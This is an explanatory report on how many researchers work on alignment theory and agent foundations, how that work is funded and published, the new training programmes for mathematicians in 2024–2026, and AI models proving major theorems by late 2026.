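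The total of 604 is also uncertain. Readers thought the numbers for Google DeepMind and Anthropic were too small. One pointed out that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen with each revision, and suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher, or about 900 to 1,200. If most of the missing people did experiments, the eight theorists would be less than 1% of the field.

### Names and ranges in the annual catalogues

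Arb Research organised its December 2025 catalogue by research agenda instead of by employer, so it includes independent theorists. Its staff spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. For most agendas, they guessed the number of full-time equivalents, named some of the people involved and listed the year's work.

| Agenda | Estimated FTEs | People named | Works listed |
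|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | None given | 8 | 10 |
| Tiling agents | 1–10 | 1 | 4 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | 5 | 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | 1–10 | 6 | 10 |
| Other corrigibility | 1–10 | 1 | 9 |
| High-actuation spaces | 1–10 | 8 | 7 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 5–10 | 8 | 4 |
| Heuristic explanations (ARC) | 1–10 | 5 | 5 |

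Behaviour alignment theory uses formal models to predict what powerful agents will do, including whether they will seek power. Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. In their work on high-actuation spaces, Sahil K and others are looking for a way to describe a system's goals that would still apply if future AI ran on very different hardware.

Adding up the second column gives a poor estimate of the total, because the resulting range of 14 to 73 leaves out the agent foundations entry. "1–10" also seems to be a default for anything small. Tiling has that range, although Demski is the only person named under it. The columns also count some people twice, as Arb Research warns. Demski and Eisenstat each appear under agent foundations and one other agenda, and Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell both appear under natural abstractions and behaviour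 alignment theory. The 45 entries in the third column therefore belong to 41 people.

The 41 people named don't necessarily all work full time. The five people Altair wanted listed for his group in 2024 added up to 2 full-time equivalents (FTEs). At that rate, 41 people would be about 16 FTEs, though staff at ARC and the AI Security Institute are more likely to work full time.

The lists also miss people. Cole Wyeth, who studies embedded versions of AIXI, wrote or co-wrote four of the works listed under agent foundations but is not among the eight people named there. Sven Neth, who wrote a paper in the same list about whether an AI system would let people switch it off, isn't named either.

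Earlier editions of the catalogue give some idea of the trend. The 2023 edition, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, mostly gave single guesses instead of ranges, often with a question mark. It estimated 2 FTEs for Kosoy's agenda, 2 for natural abstractions, 3 for behaviour alignment theory, 3 for Orthogonal's agenda and 2 for a loose group studying idealised goal-directed reasoning, a total of 12 excluding MIRI.

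These groups changed a good deal in two years. Kosoy's agenda grew from 2 people to 3. Orthogonal shrank to 1, by McAleese's count, and the group on goal-directed reasoning dropped out of the catalogue after publishing a postmortem. In 2024 the compilers moved MIRI's team to their "Graveyard" of inactive projects, noting that some of its members were continuing elsewhere. Dovetail took on its first researchers, and the catalogue began listing Demski's work as a separate agenda. The total can therefore stay similar despite a lot of turnover, which matters in a field where people learn mostly from experienced colleagues.

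### Three definitions of a theorist

Whether the field has shrunk depends mainly on who is counted. The estimates below combine McAleese's spreadsheet with the catalogues. They leave out theorists at AI companies and most research on game theory.

| Definition | 2023 | End of 2025 | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's speciality: tiling, embedded agency and logical uncertainty | 5–10 | 2–5 | Fall |
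| All agent foundations | 17–22 | 9–28 | No clear change in number; probably a falling share |
| All alignment theory | 21–34 | 28–58 | Probable growth |

For MIRI's speciality, estimates for 2023 range from five, the number of known names, to 10, McAleese's guess. The 2025 range is two to five. The minimum counts Demski and Eisenstat, and the maximum adds Garrabrant, Wyeth and James Payor, a former MIRI researcher who published a small result on tiling that year. There was no fall if all five work on these problems full time and MIRI's team never had more than five, which is possible but requires every doubtful case to go the same way.

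The 2023 figure for all of agent foundations is the 12 FTEs in that year's catalogue plus MIRI's 5 to 10. The low figure for 2025 is McAleese's 8, with his guess for Dovetail replaced by Altair's, plus Demski, Eisenstat, Wentworth and Lorell. The high figure is the 28 different people Arb Research names under the first seven agendas in its list, all counted as full-time. The true number could have fallen or risen by half. If it stayed the same while AI safety grew by 21% a year, agent foundations lost nearly a third of its share of the field in two years, and would lose half in less than four.

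The widest definition adds ARC, the theorists at the AI Security Institute, Timaeus, and Simplex, a two-person group that studies what a system must track to predict the future. Timaeus dates from 2023 and Simplex from 2024, and the institute's alignment team published its research agenda in 2025. Whether this wider group has grown depends on who is counted. McAleese's figures alone show a fall from 30 to 22, because they include MIRI's 10 in 2023 and exclude the institute's theorists in 2025. Including those theorists and the people who left MIRI but kept working shows growth instead.

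Alignment theory is not dying out, on the best available figures, though MIRI's own kind of theory has probably shrunk. People who disagree about the decline may be counting different groups. No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist, so these figures cannot show the effect of the newest training programmes.

### Published work and funding

Publications give a rough check on the headcounts. Arb Research's 2025 catalogue has roughly 800 links, of which 65, or about 8%, are for the nine theory agendas. Agent foundations and tiling together have 14, less than 2%. One experimental agenda, in which researchers attack current models to see how they fail, has 57.

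The catalogue grew from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research attributes this partly to growth in the field and partly to a more thorough search, so the totals can't measure output from year to year. Individual agendas are a little more informative:

| Agenda | Works listed in 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Heuristic explanations | 0 | 5 | 5 |
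| Natural abstractions | No separate list | 3 | 10 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | None given | 3 | 10 |

Kosoy's group and ARC published about as much in 2025 as in 2024, which is consistent with a stable number of people and a falling share. The apparent jump in the other two agendas overstates the increase in new research. One proposal by Wentworth and Lorell, about how to build an agent that accepts being shut down, is in the lists for both years. The 2025 list for natural abstractions includes both Eisenstat's paper on condensation and Demski's review of it, as well as *Factored space models*, which appeared in December 2024. Two of the ten works under agent foundations are Altair's essay about the field and his report on a fellowship he ran, which are useful to newcomers but don't contribute new theorems.

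A count of works also gives a blog post the same weight as a long proof. It would have made MIRI look idle while Garrabrant was developing logical induction, and it doesn't measure whether any of this research will help make AI safe.

Funding figures suggest that some of the people in these lists were working part time or for very little. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024, including $123,000 for Kosoy's agenda, $60,000 for Dovetail and $55,000 for Orthogonal's agenda. The combined $238,000 would pay about three researchers $80,000 each for one year. The figures are incomplete, because some grants are private, and Kosoy also had support through a related project. But the same review lists $700,050 for Timaeus and $1.7 million for ARC, which study trained networks. The Center for AI Safety, which does experimental work and advocacy,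 had $9.8 million.

### Theory written by experimental teams

Any headcount of theorists misses people who mostly run experiments but sometimes prove theorems, such as Google DeepMind's researchers on causal incentives. They use causal models to study what agents are and what gives them a reason to misbehave. *Robust agents learn causal world models*, one of their 2024 papers, proves that an agent which copes well with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. This is agent foundations work, though it isn't called that. In 2023 a member of the group put its size at 4 to 8 full-time researchers, depending on how the hours of several doctoral students were counted. McAleese's dataset lists Google DeepMind under miscellaneous research.

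More recent work concerns the training of language models. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, where it describes how natural selection changes the average level of a trait in a population. In a model, the population is the set of answers it might give to a prompt, and training makes some of them more likely. Let *s* be an answer's score for some trait and *w* the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. If each answer's score is fixed, then

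change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *s*) ÷ average of *w*,

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together. The full equation has a second term for changes in the scores themselves, which is zero here.

Suppose half of a model's answers are good and half are bad, and that 80% of the good answers sound confident but only 20% of the bad ones do. Half of all answers then sound confident. A training step rewards only quality, multiplying the probability of each good answer by 1.2 and of each bad one by 0.8. Good answers now make up 60% of the total, so the share that sounds confident is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%. The covariance is 0.06 and the average of *w* is 1, so the equation gives the same increase of 6 percentage points. Confidence became more common because it correlates with quality, even though it was never rewarded itself, and a less desirable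 trait could spread in the same way.

The researchers first tested this on a simple artificial policy, a table of probabilities for a fixed set of actions. The reward depended on a hidden measure of quality, and they varied how closely a trait was associated with that measure. Traits associated with higher reward became more common and those associated with lower reward became rarer, as the equation predicts. The researchers then tested whether the equation also tracks traits in the outputs and internal activity of small language models during training.

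Such work could easily take up more staff time than the rest of alignment theory. If the people on McAleese's list spent 5% of their hours on it, that would be 30 FTEs, about the low estimate for all alignment theory in 2025, though nobody has measured the real proportion. But these researchers start from an existing training process and can quickly check whether their equations describe it, so they get little practice at choosing a formalisation before there is a system to test.

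## New programmes for mathematicians, 2024 to 2026

Mathematicians who wanted to learn alignment theory had far more programmes to apply to in 2026 than when MIRI closed its team. Iliad, a nonprofit for applied mathematics in alignment, announced six intensive courses and five fellowship cohorts for that year. But most of the new programmes spend only a small part of their time on agent foundations, and few lead to a paid job in that field.

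### Iliad's conferences

Iliad's conference series began in the summer of 2024. For the third meeting, in Berkeley from 3 to 7 August 2026, Iliad planned for 150 to 200 people, charged nothing for tickets and left participants to propose and lead the sessions. Agent foundations was one of several subjects, which also included singular learning theory, debate between AI systems as a way to supervise them, and computational mechanics, which studies what information any good predictor of a process must track.

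A smaller series of meetings covers only agent foundations. The third, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 2 to 6 March 2026, had room for about 35 people. Iliad listed the topics as decision theory, logical induction, causality, learning theory, abstractions and bounded optimality (how well an agent can do with limited computing power). Much of that list resembles MIRI's old agenda. The meeting's capacity exceeded the highest estimate of full-time equivalents in agent foundations at the end of 2025, which was 28, presumably because such meetings attract students and academics who spend only part of their time on the subject.

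A week of talks doesn't teach a beginner the field, however, and in 2026 Iliad added a course.

### The Iliad Intensive

The first Iliad Intensive ran for four weeks in London in April 2026, with classes from ten until six on weekdays and a new subject every day. Iliad looks mainly for mathematical ability, which usually means a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Students receive $5,000 towards travel and housing, as well as office space and meals on weekdays.

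Iliad accepted 16 of the 40 people who applied for the April Intensive. Early demand was modest compared with MIRI's summer fellowship, which attracted more than 170 applications in 2018, though people had only a few weeks' notice of the Intensive. Iliad told one reader, who had taken university courses in calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, that this background would probably have been enough.

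The April timetable had 20 modules, one for each day. Sorted by subject, they look like this:

| Subject | Days | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| How neural networks learn | 5 | Deep learning (two days), singular learning theory, training dynamics, data attribution |
| Agent foundations, broadly defined | 4 | Agent foundations, idealised agency, world models, abstractions |
| Alignment in general | 4 | Introduction, current practice, the field, learning rewards from people |
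| Interpretability | 3 | Mechanistic interpretability, how networks represent beliefs, worst-case interpretability |
| Other safety research | 2 | Debate, hidden messages and backdoors |
| Background skills | 2 | Machine learning engineering, reinforcement learning |

Learning theory and interpretability together had eight days, twice as many as agent foundations. Iliad itself counts nine days for learning and interpretability and five for agency, because it groups abstractions with interpretability and treats both reinforcement learning and reward learning as agency. Only one module was called "Agent Foundations". Iliad is therefore training people for alignment theory as a whole, and mostly for the parts that deal with neural networks.

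The agent foundations day covered most of what MIRI's team had worked on. Its topics were the Löbian obstacle, tiling, logical induction, functional decision theory and its relatives, arguments about consistent preferences, and the thermodynamics of optimisation. There were about six and a half hours of teaching, or roughly an hour per topic. Students can learn in an hour why a proof-seeking agent cannot trust its successor, but that leaves little time to try a repair and see it fail.

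On the day about idealised agency, students proved results about AIXI, including that it learns to perform well in any environment where that is possible. The day on abstractions included Eisenstat's theory of condensation, so newcomers are already studying research by a former member of MIRI's team.

About 20 people helped write the course, which Iliad has published with lecture notes, exercises and solutions. A student anywhere can now work through it alone, as Soares did with MIRI's reading list in 2013. Publishing the course may matter more than the 16 places, since few good textbooks connect these subjects.

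Publication also let a specialist find fault with it. The course introduces coherence arguments with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A clever trader can lead such an agent round the circle, charging for each swap, until it is back where it started with less money. From this the course concludes that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must act as if it had a utility function, which gives every outcome a consistent score. The specialist had disputed this conclusion in an earlier essay and thought that the debate had mostly gone their way, so they were surprised that the notes did not mention it. An agent might, for example, have no settled preference between some outcomes and still avoid losses, as long as it never accepts something worse than an option it has already given up. (The module on idealised agency does discuss what happens if an agent breaks some of the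 usual axioms.)

The April participants liked the course overall and recommended it to others. Iliad admitted that the teaching was uneven and that not everyone was convinced by the choice of topics. It has not published how many of the 16 went on to do research or find a job.

### Iliad's fellowships

Iliad intended the Intensive to lead into mentored research. It had earlier run a residency in London with PIBBSS (now Principles of Intelligence), a programme that brings scientists from other fields into AI safety. The residency was for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science. According to Principles of Intelligence, it lasted six weeks and paid $6,000 to $15,000 depending on experience. In 2026 Iliad split the residency into the taught Intensive and a three-month fellowship, and said that students who did very well in the Intensive could move on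 to the fellowship. For the fellowship, which is more selective, Iliad looks for the kind of person who would be doing a doctorate in a mathematical subject, but it does not require the degree.

The first fellowship ran from June to August, with Principles of Intelligence as partner. According to Iliad, the second, from 7 September to 4 December, offered $6,000 a month for travel and housing. That is slightly more than the $5,000 stipend at MATS. Iliad scheduled further Intensives for June, August, September, October and November, alternating between London and Berkeley. If every Intensive took 16 people, about 96 would have completed the course by the end of November.

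Iliad (2026) then added three more fellowship cohorts, starting in October, November and December, because it had enough good applicants and believed people should enter the field as soon as possible, given how little time was left before AI became dangerous. The October cohort lasts 11 weeks and the other two last 14, including an optional two-week break.

A mathematician could spend four months in 2026 learning alignment theory with Iliad's support, but Iliad has not announced any longer positions for people who finish. It hopes to help found research groups like Timaeus and Simplex. The new groups could eventually employ some of these mathematicians, but Timaeus and Simplex both study trained networks.

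### AFFINE's seminar near Prague

AFFINE was originally meant to give the theorists who had left MIRI an institution of their own. It applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several of them, but received only small amounts. One of its organisers concluded that the researchers would probably have to keep applying for money separately, and hoped that someone would join AFFINE and make it a better institution for them.

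By 2026 AFFINE had turned to training newcomers. Its *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) asked donors for $179,520 to run a month-long seminar. With up to $1.6 million in total, AFFINE would also support about ten of the best participants for another 11 months. By mid-February a private funder had agreed to pay for the seminar, but AFFINE was still looking for money for the rest.

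The organisers had estimated that the seminar alone would achieve 44% of the full programme's value, and that adding a minimal fellowship, for about $60,000 more, would raise this to 70%. Benson-Tilsen urged donors to fund at least the minimal fellowship. He thought that people need several years to learn how to approach the alignment problem, and that much of what they learned in a month might be wasted if nothing followed. When another reader asked how $60,000 could buy so much, an organiser explained that it would give perhaps three to seven people a very small stipend and a room in a shared residence in Blackpool, but admitted that this was probably too optimistic.

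Applicants to the AFFINE seminar needed strong technical skills but no knowledge of AI safety. AFFINE also welcomed philosophers, company founders and science writers, and it wanted people who worked well in a team. Richard Ngo, who later taught at the seminar, thought that selecting team players was a bad way to find outstanding scientists, and he cared more about clear thinking than technical skill. Bagiński and Roberts explained in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar* that AFFINE added an online version because so many people had applied.

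The seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May in a country house at Hostačov, near Prague. AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)* promised free accommodation and food. Thirty people attended in person, at a budgeted cost of about $6,000 each. AFFINE credits 19 mentors, including Demski, Kosoy and Ngo, though some taught only briefly and Demski gave at least one of his talks remotely.

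### Teaching one another

AFFINE had participants teach each other instead of relying mainly on mentors. Its organisers believed that there were too few good mentors, and that beginners who follow a single guide do not learn to set their own direction. Participants chose topics from a list of ideas that might matter for alignment, then read and talked until they understood one well enough to explain it. They could then offer to teach it through an app AFFINE had built, and anyone who wanted to learn it could arrange a session. The teacher was supposed to benefit as much as the student, because explaining an idea often exposes gaps in one's understanding.

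Having participants teach each other is a sensible response to a shortage of mentors, at least for existing ideas. A participant who understands quantilisation can explain it to five others while the mentors do something else. Peers are less useful to someone choosing a new formalisation, because they have no more experience than that person and may all miss the same mistake.

Johannes C. Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research, raised a similar objection before the seminar. His students tended either to find an easier problem that did not matter much or to leave and study mathematics. Linear algebra may be difficult, he wrote, but at least a student knows what to do next. He thought AFFINE's proposal explained how people would study but not how they would learn to keep working on a problem with no obvious next step. Mateusz Bagiński, who created the seminar, answered that participants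 first had to understand the problem and the failed attempts to solve it. The most promising would learn research skills over the following 11 months, though he did not expect most people to succeed. Mayer still supported the project and became one of its mentors. AFFINE was still hoping to start a longer fellowship after the seminar ended, so the part of the plan meant to answer Mayer's objection had not begun.

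AFFINE also wrote in its account of the month that participants did not believe its assurance that nobody would judge them on what they produced, and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers had more success when they stated the goal outright and told participants to avoid experiments and anything they could finish in a month. AFFINE wants future participants to have fewer scheduled events and more time at a whiteboard.

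A month after the seminar, participants gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. They were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people they had met there. The scores are participants' own ratings of an enjoyable month in the country, and AFFINE's organisers said the numbers did not matter much. The survey results are better evidence that AFFINE built a network than that it trained theorists.

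Some of the thirty did not want to be theorists. They worked, or hoped to work, in governance or public communication because they wanted to give researchers more time. The organisers first saw this as a flaw in a theory seminar, but decided to invite such people deliberately after some of them said the month was much more useful than events about governance. That may be good for AI policy, but the number of participants therefore overstates how many new researchers the seminar could supply.

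AFFINE remained short of money. In the summer it asked for enough to pay its three organisers the minimum wage for two months while they planned a second seminar for January 2027 and looked for mentors. It was also discussing a collaboration with Principles of Intelligence. It has not announced any research posts for the first seminar's participants or published what they did afterwards.

### Dovetail

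Dovetail, Altair's research group, is much smaller and works only on agent foundations. In the retrospective on its first fellowship, Dovetail is unusually frank about how slowly people learn the subject. Altair advertised the fellowship in September 2024 and received 14 applications. He interviewed four people, accepted three and added someone who had worked with him at AI Safety Camp. The Long-Term Future Fund gave him $60,000, and he paid the fellows $25 an hour.

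Altair turned some applicants away because they knew too little mathematics or had no particular interest in agent foundations, and others because they were too advanced for him to help. He seriously doubted his own ability because he had not produced a research result in three years and could not follow the technical details of four separate projects. He was impressed by the applicants and wished he could pay more of them. A small field can lose good candidates because it has no money to pay some and no mentor expert enough to help others.

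After three months and about 1,000 hours of paid work, the fellows had written four explanations of existing ideas, two posts with small original results and two essays, but no papers. Dovetail found that it took about three months just to bring people up to speed, as it had at AI Safety Camp. Altair contrasted this with short experimental projects, in which people can train a small model, test a hypothesis and write a coherent paper even if the result surprises them. He also blamed himself in part, because he had let each fellow choose a favourite project and they collaborated less than they might have as a result. Writing explanations also left the fellows less time to work on theorems.

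The fellowship had cost about $24,000 in wages by then, so Altair could afford to extend it by several months. He expected the extension to bring total spending to about $60,000, the whole of the grant. The extra months would give people who had just learned the basics a chance to use them.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, gave Dovetail a grant for its next round, to pay more people over the following year. Dovetail (2025) offered a ten-week fellowship at a full-time rate of £36,000 a year and said it would extend some of these posts to a full year. It expected to take four to six people, from enthusiastic undergraduates to postdocs, and preferred applicants in Britain. Applicants had to be ready for graduate mathematics but did not need to know agent foundations. Dovetail now estimated that people needed about six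 weeks to understand how the field's ideas related to its research problems, and more than ten weeks to get results.

After two interviews, Dovetail paid each remaining applicant £200 to spend six to ten hours developing a project proposal, then discussed the proposal with them for an hour. This short trial of research is expensive for a small group, but it tests whether someone can find a workable problem, which an ordinary mathematics test would not.

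One of the suggested projects began with a theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues that a policy able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its whole environment. For example, if an agent reliably picks the more likely of two outcomes, someone who offers it enough pairs can work out the probabilities behind its choices. Santiago Cifuentes, a Dovetail fellow, extended the result to agents that act partly at random and to worlds that they cannot fully observe. He announced a talk on it for 31 January 2026. Dovetail also scheduled talks by Léo Cymbalista, Winter Cross, Margot Stakenborg and Guillermo Martin as their fellowships ended.

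Dovetail's second round produced a new mathematical result and a real, if short, job. Altair had hoped to employ people full time for at least a year, and the ARIA grant made that possible. Dovetail has not published how many fellows received the longer contract or what they did afterwards.

### CORAL and the PIBBSS fellowship

Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), has a clearer research programme and many problems ready for other people to work on. In one of these, agents have to predict each other, and their true behaviour may be too complicated to appear among any agent's hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel try to avoid this with infra-Bayesianism, which lets an agent plan without knowing that one of its hypotheses is exactly right.

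CORAL has only these two researchers. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an appeal on a website where donors can choose projects to fund, Kosoy sought money to hire and train a third for about a year, but it raised nothing. She reported spending about $400,000 in the previous year, from ARIA, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, a donor lottery and MIRI. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund paid Kosoy personally, so MIRI continued to support at least one theorist outside its own staff.

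Newcomers can still reach CORAL through the PIBBSS summer fellowship, where Kosoy was a mentor in 2026. The fellowship lasts three months and takes about 20 people a year, most of whom do not work on agent foundations. Kosoy expects much more of applicants than Iliad or Dovetail do. Her typical applicant is a doctoral student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science who has already proved original theorems, and she prefers people who have published. Fellows study her theory, choose from a list of projects and usually write a more rigorous account of an idea she has only sketched.

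The best of them may then receive a paid fellowship at CORAL. This is close to the full pipeline, with a course, a mentor and a post under the same researcher. But the fellowships depend on funding, and CORAL could not raise enough for even one more person.

At least one PIBBSS fellow has gone on to teach. Bagiński, a 2024 fellow mentored by Benson-Tilsen, ran AFFINE's seminar two years later. Principles of Intelligence also supports established researchers for six to twelve months at $6,000 to $10,000 a month, which is closer to a job than most fellowships are. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains that its author donated $25,000 because PIBBSS mainly supports basic research. The donor thinks some of this research has a low chance of success but might be critical if alignment turns out to be much harder than expected.

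### AIXI Labs

The AIXI research community is short of supervisors because more students want to work with Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, than he has time to advise. *Launching new AIXI research community website* describes his plan to connect these students with other senior researchers, hold regular meetings and perhaps fund some independent work. The community also held a textbook reading group and planned a symposium at Oxford in July 2026. *Third symposium on AIT and ML* describes the event's particular focus as the use of algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics behind AIXI, in AI safety.

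In 2026 Cole Wyeth founded AIXI Labs in London, with Hutter as research director and Aram Ebtekar as a research scientist. The group studies variants of AIXI to learn which risks a very general agent would pose and which safeguards might work, then tries to transfer the results to agents built from language models. AIXI Labs announced two research fellows, Gabriel Leuenberger and Yegon Kim, and was working with two PIBBSS fellows, Mikhail Mironov and Damini Kusum. Its next fellowship was open to researchers worldwide, according to a listing by Arts Lounge NYC (2026).

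A reader of the announcement questioned whether AIXI is the right model. AIXI maximises whatever reward it receives, regardless of what its designers meant by it. Developers of real systems use rewards to indicate the behaviour they want, usually in short tasks with results that are fairly easy to judge. The reader therefore saw little reason to expect more capable systems to become like AIXI. AIXI Labs replied to another critic that language models are the best approximation to AIXI known so far, and that it wants a theory of what they do. It also said it would advise developers against training models to be more like AIXI.

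AIXI Labs has the best-paid opening of any of these small groups, but the job is mostly experimental. The lab offered £120,000 to £160,000 a year for someone with a proven ability to design and run experiments on language-model agents. Candidates did not need to know the theory, only enough mathematics to learn it quickly. The founders said the next round of fellows would do more empirical work. Wyeth was moving away from curiosity-driven agent foundations, partly because he had come to think little time was left and partly because his views about the limits of language models had led him to make poor predictions.

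AIXI Labs, which is named after one of the subject's central ideas, wanted what MATS calls a Connector. A mathematician who learned the subject at an Intensive might therefore not qualify for a job there unless they could also run experiments.

### Public money and a large new employer

The British government has become an important source of money for alignment theory. ARIA has supported Dovetail and CORAL. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched a larger fund, the Alignment Project, with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. It later grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

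More than 800 applicants from 42 countries applied for funding in the first round. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute invited 101 of them to submit full proposals and chose 60, about one in thirteen of the original applicants. The fund had an average of £450,000 per project, more than CORAL spends in a year. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million and says recipients could also receive computing power and advice from the institute's researchers.

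Much of this work is theoretical, but little of what the institute highlighted is agent foundations. Its three examples are an AI system designed to judge evidence without pursuing goals, a study by economists of how rules and incentives could control AI, and a method to make neural network training more predictable. AIXI Labs also received a grant. The fund attracted established academics to alignment. Many of them probably already had university posts, so this support differs from a salary for someone who has just finished a fellowship.

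The funding may not continue either. The institute first said that another round would open in the summer of 2026, but later said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely that year. It does expect to offer other academic grants.

Several members of the institute's alignment team, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, joined researchers from Timaeus to found Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is certain and the rest depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Resolution promises salaries well above those at universities and other nonprofits. It hopes to employ the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, which might be more people than worked on all alignment theory at the end of 2025. Agent foundations is one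 of its research interests, along with learning theory, debate and several others.

Experienced theorists may now find work at Resolution, which has more money than MIRI ever had. But Resolution does not plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, and it acknowledges that it may make things harder for them by hiring experienced researchers whom other new organisations need. Some of those researchers would otherwise be available to teach. Resolution has a small budget for grants to others and is talking to training organisations, but it has not committed to a number of junior posts.

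### What happened to the 2026 cohorts

None of the new theory programmes has published job outcomes for a 2026 cohort.

| Programme | People in 2026 | Results published | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iliad Intensive | 16 in April | General feedback and course materials | Iliad fellowship of about three months |
| Iliad fellowship | First cohort from June to August | None | No post announced |
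| AFFINE seminar | 30 in person | Participants' ratings | No post announced |
| Dovetail fellowship | At least 5 finishing early in the year | Research talks | Contract of up to a year for some |
| PIBBSS fellowship with Kosoy | Number not announced | None | Fellowship at CORAL if it has money |
| AIXI Labs | 2 of its own fellows and 2 from PIBBSS | None | One advertised job, mainly experimental |

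ARENA, a five-week course in the engineering skills needed for alignment research, shows that a programme can quickly collect information about participants' job outcomes. It finished its eighth round on 26 June 2026, and its report on that round covers the alignment jobs participants had already found. ARENA also counted eight others who were applying for such jobs and five who planned to. A theory course could ask the same questions, though it would probably report lower numbers because engineers have more employers to choose from.

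It is too early to know the outcomes for most of Iliad's fellows. The autumn fellowship ended on 4 December 2026, and the cohorts that began in November and December are due to finish in February and March 2027.

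## Whether AI that proves theorems makes human theorists less needed

By December 2026, AI models had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so Iliad, AFFINE and Dovetail were training people for work that AI could already partly do. A theorist chooses a question, turns it into mathematics and proves something about it. With AI, the proving takes much less human effort. There is less evidence that AI can choose good questions or invent good definitions, which is much of the work in agent foundations.

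### What AI had proved by December 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, or roughly eleven for each family. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs also came in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

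On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem known as 3-SAT. The problem is to determine whether any setting of a group of yes-or-no variables meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* possible settings. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the hardest cases, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI's model found an algorithm that eventually beats this bound however small *c* is. For example, a running time of 2^√*n* would be shorter than 2^(*n*/100) once *n* exceeds 10,000.

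OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that Anthropic's model reached a nearly identical proof, also on 16 October.

The invariant subspace problem is about operators, which transform the vectors in a space. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every operator has an invariant subspace because it has at least one direction that it only rescales. An operator on an infinite-dimensional space may have no such direction. The shift, for example, turns (*x*₁, *x*₂, …) into (0, *x*₁, …) and rescales nothing, but sequences that begin with zero still begin with zero after the shift, so they form an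 invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space used in quantum physics, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that presents an operator with no invariant subspace. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that Claude built the operator as the limit of operators assembled from blocks on ever larger finite-dimensional spaces. Claude had read OpenAI's solution to an easier problem nine days before it finished the proof. OpenAI had separated the blocks with projections that commute with the operator. The range of any such projection is an invariant subspace, so that construction could not settle the harder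 problem. Claude instead linked copies of a block through small perturbations.

Mathematicians had precisely stated the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem long before anyone tried to solve them with AI, but agent foundations has few problems stated that precisely.

### Choosing, formalising and proving in tiling

Research on tiling took a lot of work before the first proof. Someone had to ask when an agent could rely on a successor smarter than itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff then made the question precise by having both agents act only on proofs. The Löbian obstacle then followed from Löb's theorem, which was already known. A late-2026 model could probably derive the obstacle from the formal setup without help, and could test many proposed repairs in the time a person needs to test one.

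| Task | Example from tiling | What AI does now | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | When can an agent rely on a more capable successor? | Finds new results while working on other tasks | Whether it can tell which questions matter for safety |
| Formalising | Defining "trust" and "successor" | Translates existing mathematics into Lean | Whether it can define an idea that nobody has defined well |
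| Proving | Deriving the Löbian obstacle or testing a repair | Proves many hard theorems with little help | Very little, once the statement is fixed |

*Understanding Trust* defines trust as a preference not to modify the other agent, and this definition shows why the formalising is difficult. Let *V*(0) be the value that a parent agent expects if it leaves its successor alone, and *V*(*m*) the value it expects after a modification *m*. A simple version of the condition is that *V*(0) ≥ *V*(*m*) for every *m*. If a theorist asks a model for agents that meet this condition, one correct answer is a parent that is indifferent to everything, because all the values are then equal. Lean would accept the theorem, but this parent would trust any successor, including a dangerous one.

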